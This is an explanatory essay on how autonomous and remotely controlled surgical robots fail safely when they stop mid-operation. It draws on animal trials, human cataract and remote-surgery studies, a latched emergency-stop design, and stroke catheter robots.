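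A stop looks harmless in experiments on dead tissue because nothing bleeds. If the clip applier froze half closed on a nicked artery, the team could spend ten minutes on the problem without affecting the result. A live patient losing 100 mL a minute would lose 50 to 200 mL of blood during even an instrument change of 30 seconds to two minutes. The test for success can also be easier on dead tissue. Zbinden and colleagues required the first clip to stay on the duct after the applier opened, but nobody can check on dead tissue whether a clip on an artery would hold against blood pressure.

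A living body would also make it harder for the robot to recover, because breathing moves the target and blood can hide it from the cameras. The robot relied partly on cameras on its wrists, which ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* describes as too bulky for keyhole ports. Losing them could make failures much harder to detect, since the failure detector that Huang, Cai and colleagues tested did much worse with a more distant camera.

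### Live pigs and other live animals

Krieger said in July 2025 that live pigs were the next step. Zbinden and colleagues tested a variant, again on tissue outside the body, but other groups have reported work in live animals. In 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that its system had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal.

The Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot went further in December 2025, when its Toumai robot did nearly the whole operation without human control, according to Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig*. The company's own account, reprinted in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical robotics newsletter *医疗机器人产业资讯* (2026), specifies that the robot autonomously carried out core steps, including clipping and cutting the bile duct, in a 30 kg pig. The company reported that the robot succeeded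 in 88% of these steps and adjusted its movements as it went, and that the operation as a whole was a success.

The company's account does not give the number of steps, so 88% could mean 7 of 8 or 22 of 25. It also does not explain what happened in the other 12%. If the robot missed and tried again, that would be the same kind of recovery as in SRT-H. If a person had to step in, it would be one of the few takeovers from an autonomous robot in a live animal, and the most useful part of the experiment for judging stops. The account establishes that the operation took place, but does not give enough detail to judge how safely the robot failed.

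The same newsletter carries a January 2026 report from another Chinese company, Tuodao Medical, that its robot automatically used a grasper and an electric hook together to seal and cut tissue in a live animal. The report casts doubt on Yee and colleagues' belief that theirs was the first learned policy to use electrosurgery in a live animal.

An experiment with a robot steered by a person shows more clearly what an unplanned stop looks like. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian used a robot to free the gallbladder of a live pig. For 3.7 of the 32.5 minutes of robotic work (11%), the robot received no updates about its own state, and the team had to restart the software. The researchers reasonably left the interruption out of their analysis of movement, so their figures for how well the robot moved cover only the time when it was working. If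 a vessel had been bleeding at 100 mL a minute during the interruption, the pig would have lost 370 mL, roughly a fifth of the blood in a 30 kg animal.

### Cataract surgery in people

In October 2025, the surgeon Uday Devgan performed the first ten human cataract operations with the Polaris robot from Horizon Surgical Systems. A cataract operation replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. According to Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of the operations, and in the other five he controlled it for part of the time and supervised it for the rest. Krader does not report how much of each operation the robot did under supervision. Devgan reported no complications, but five operations without a complication are compatible with a rate as high as 45%.

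Devgan compares supervision to using a Tesla's autopilot, where the car drives while a person watches. Krader does not explain how the surgeon takes over, which is the part of the comparison most relevant to stopping. A driver can take the wheel at once, and the car can often pull over, but a surgeon has to take control of an instrument that is already inside the eye.

The robot used in October had one arm to hold the eye still and another to work inside it. If a fault stopped only the arm holding the eye, the eye could move against the other instrument. If both arms froze, the patient could still move their head. A safe response might be to withdraw the instrument along the path it came in by, but only if the robot could still locate the instrument and was not holding tissue. The newer version has a second arm inside the eye, so it would have to withdraw two instruments.

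### An emergency stop that stays on

*RoboAssist*, the humanoid that fetches objects for a surgeon, has two rules for when it may move again after stopping. Its handover monitor lets it resume once the situation looks safe, but its emergency stop is latched, meaning it stays on until a signal arrives from outside the robot.

Three detectors can trigger the latched stop. They look for abnormal force, joints moving too fast, and joints that keep oscillating. The rule is

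ℓₜ = eₜ ∨ (ℓₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬rₜ)

Here ℓₜ is 1 if the stop is on at time t, eₜ is 1 if a detector finds a problem, and rₜ is 1 if someone has sent the recovery signal. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The stop is on if there is a problem now, or if it was already on and nobody has sent the recovery signal. It therefore stays on after the readings return to normal, and a recovery signal can't clear it while a detector still finds a problem.

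In five tests outside its cameras' view, the robot protected itself and the people around it every time. With the emergency stop disabled, it did so in 40% of tests. This suggests the stop helped, but with so few tests the difference could be chance. The force detector responded in 20 milliseconds, while the monitor that interprets camera images took 4.8 seconds. A robot moving at 10 mm a second would travel 0.2 mm before the detector responded and nearly 5 cm before the monitor did.

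The team tested RoboAssist, which does not cut, in simulated surgery. On a robot that performs surgery, a latch would let an assistant reach in without worrying that the arms might suddenly restart. But RoboAssist's latch blocks every later movement command, so on such a robot it might have to wait for a half-closed clip to close before engaging. The designers would also have to make sure someone who could send the recovery signal was always available.

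### When the supervisor is somewhere else

The surgeon supervising a robot may not be in the room. Devgan expects surgeons to supervise cataract robots from a few feet or a few thousand miles away. The closest example in people so far is remote surgery, in which a surgeon steers the robot over a network.

In a randomised trial of urological surgery at five Chinese hospitals, remote surgery was no worse than local surgery on the main clinical outcomes, according to a summary by Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Wang, Xia and colleagues published the trial in the BMJ in January 2026. MicroPort MedBot's *Clinical Study Published in Hepatobiliary Surgery and Nutrition* (2026) describes a remote operation to remove part of the pancreas from a patient in Nanning, with no network interruption.

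These results suggest that the link usually stays connected. They can't show what happens to a bleeding patient when it fails, because that would require a failure at a dangerous moment. Researchers could test this safely by cutting the link during a simulated operation and timing how long the local team takes to control the bleeding.

Distance alone is a much smaller problem than a lost link, which stops the robot and cuts off the surgeon at the same moment. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip between a surgeon and a robot 3,000 miles apart takes about 50 milliseconds, plus delays in the network equipment. In the earlier calculations, the chance of a stop and the chance that nobody could take over in time were separate. A broken cable can cause both, which makes a stop much more likely to happen when the surgeon can't help.

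An autonomous robot could at least finish closing a clip after the link failed. It would be unsupervised, however, so the hospital would have to decide beforehand which actions it could finish alone. Someone beside the patient would still have to do the rest of the operation. The FDA's draft guidance for surgical robots excludes autonomous systems and remote teleoperation, so it does not specify who that should be.

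The design of the robot can make a local takeover easier. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes how surgeons steered humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robots had no suitable clip applier, so the team moved one robotic arm aside, placed the clips with hand-held instruments, and then resumed using the robot, all without having to undock it. The team planned this switch, but the same access could save time when a robot stops beside a bleeding artery.

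### Will the supervisor be ready?

Supervisors can lose track of what an automatic system is doing, as the FDA's guidance on machines that regulate the body warns. The rabbit experiment avoided most of this problem because the policy controlled each operation for no more than 34 seconds, and the surgeon had to follow it closely to press the keys. If a better program had recognised the phases, the surgeon would have had less to do and might have paid less attention. Neither the rabbit study nor SRT-H measured how quickly a supervisor could take over from a working robot.

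Some of the expected benefits of autonomy could make a takeover harder. Krieger suggests in the Science Friday interview that robots could do parts of an operation late in the day, when the surgeon might be tired. If the robot stopped, the tired surgeon would have to finish the operation without having done the earlier steps. Devgan expects robots to make every surgeon's results as good as those of the best surgeons. If they did, a stop would leave the patient relying on the surgeon's own skill, and results would drop most for the surgeons the robot had helped most.

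Surgeons would also get little practice at taking over. Machine faults cause roughly 50 to 90 conversions per 100,000 operations on today's robots, so a surgeon who did 200 robotic operations a year would face one about every six to ten years. Autonomous robots may well fail more often at first, but their supervisors will get less practice as the robots improve.

For now, many surgeons still practise the backup method. Yee and colleagues cite a US sample from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons did 75.8% of minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments and the rest with a robot. The hand-held share will fall if more of this work moves to robots. The sample doesn't show how quickly skill fades without practice, or how often surgeons practise open surgery, which they may need when a patient is bleeding heavily. Regular drills could make up for some of the lost practice, since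 teams in the Dresden drills were still faster months later.

### A catheter that stops in the brain

Finding someone to take over is an especially serious problem for the stroke robots in ARPA-H's 2026 autonomous surgery programme. In many strokes, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. A specialist can guide a catheter, a long thin tube, through the blood vessels to the clot and pull the clot out. An autonomous robot would do some or all of this itself.

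If the robot stops before the catheter reaches the clot, the catheter may do no further damage, but the artery stays blocked and brain cells keep dying. Finishing the current action may not help much either. Closing a clip takes two seconds and stops the bleeding, but advancing the catheter another centimetre leaves the clot in place. The robot might need to continue for several minutes to help the patient, and a fault during that time could push the catheter through a vessel wall.

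The best fallback would be a specialist who could take over the catheter by hand. A large stroke centre might have one in the next room, but a robot like this would be most valuable in a hospital without one, where a stop could mean transferring the patient to another hospital with the artery still blocked. A remote specialist could help if the robot still obeyed commands and the link worked. If the robot itself had failed, the local staff would at least need to know how to remove the catheter safely, and the hospital would need an ambulance or helicopter ready before the procedure began.
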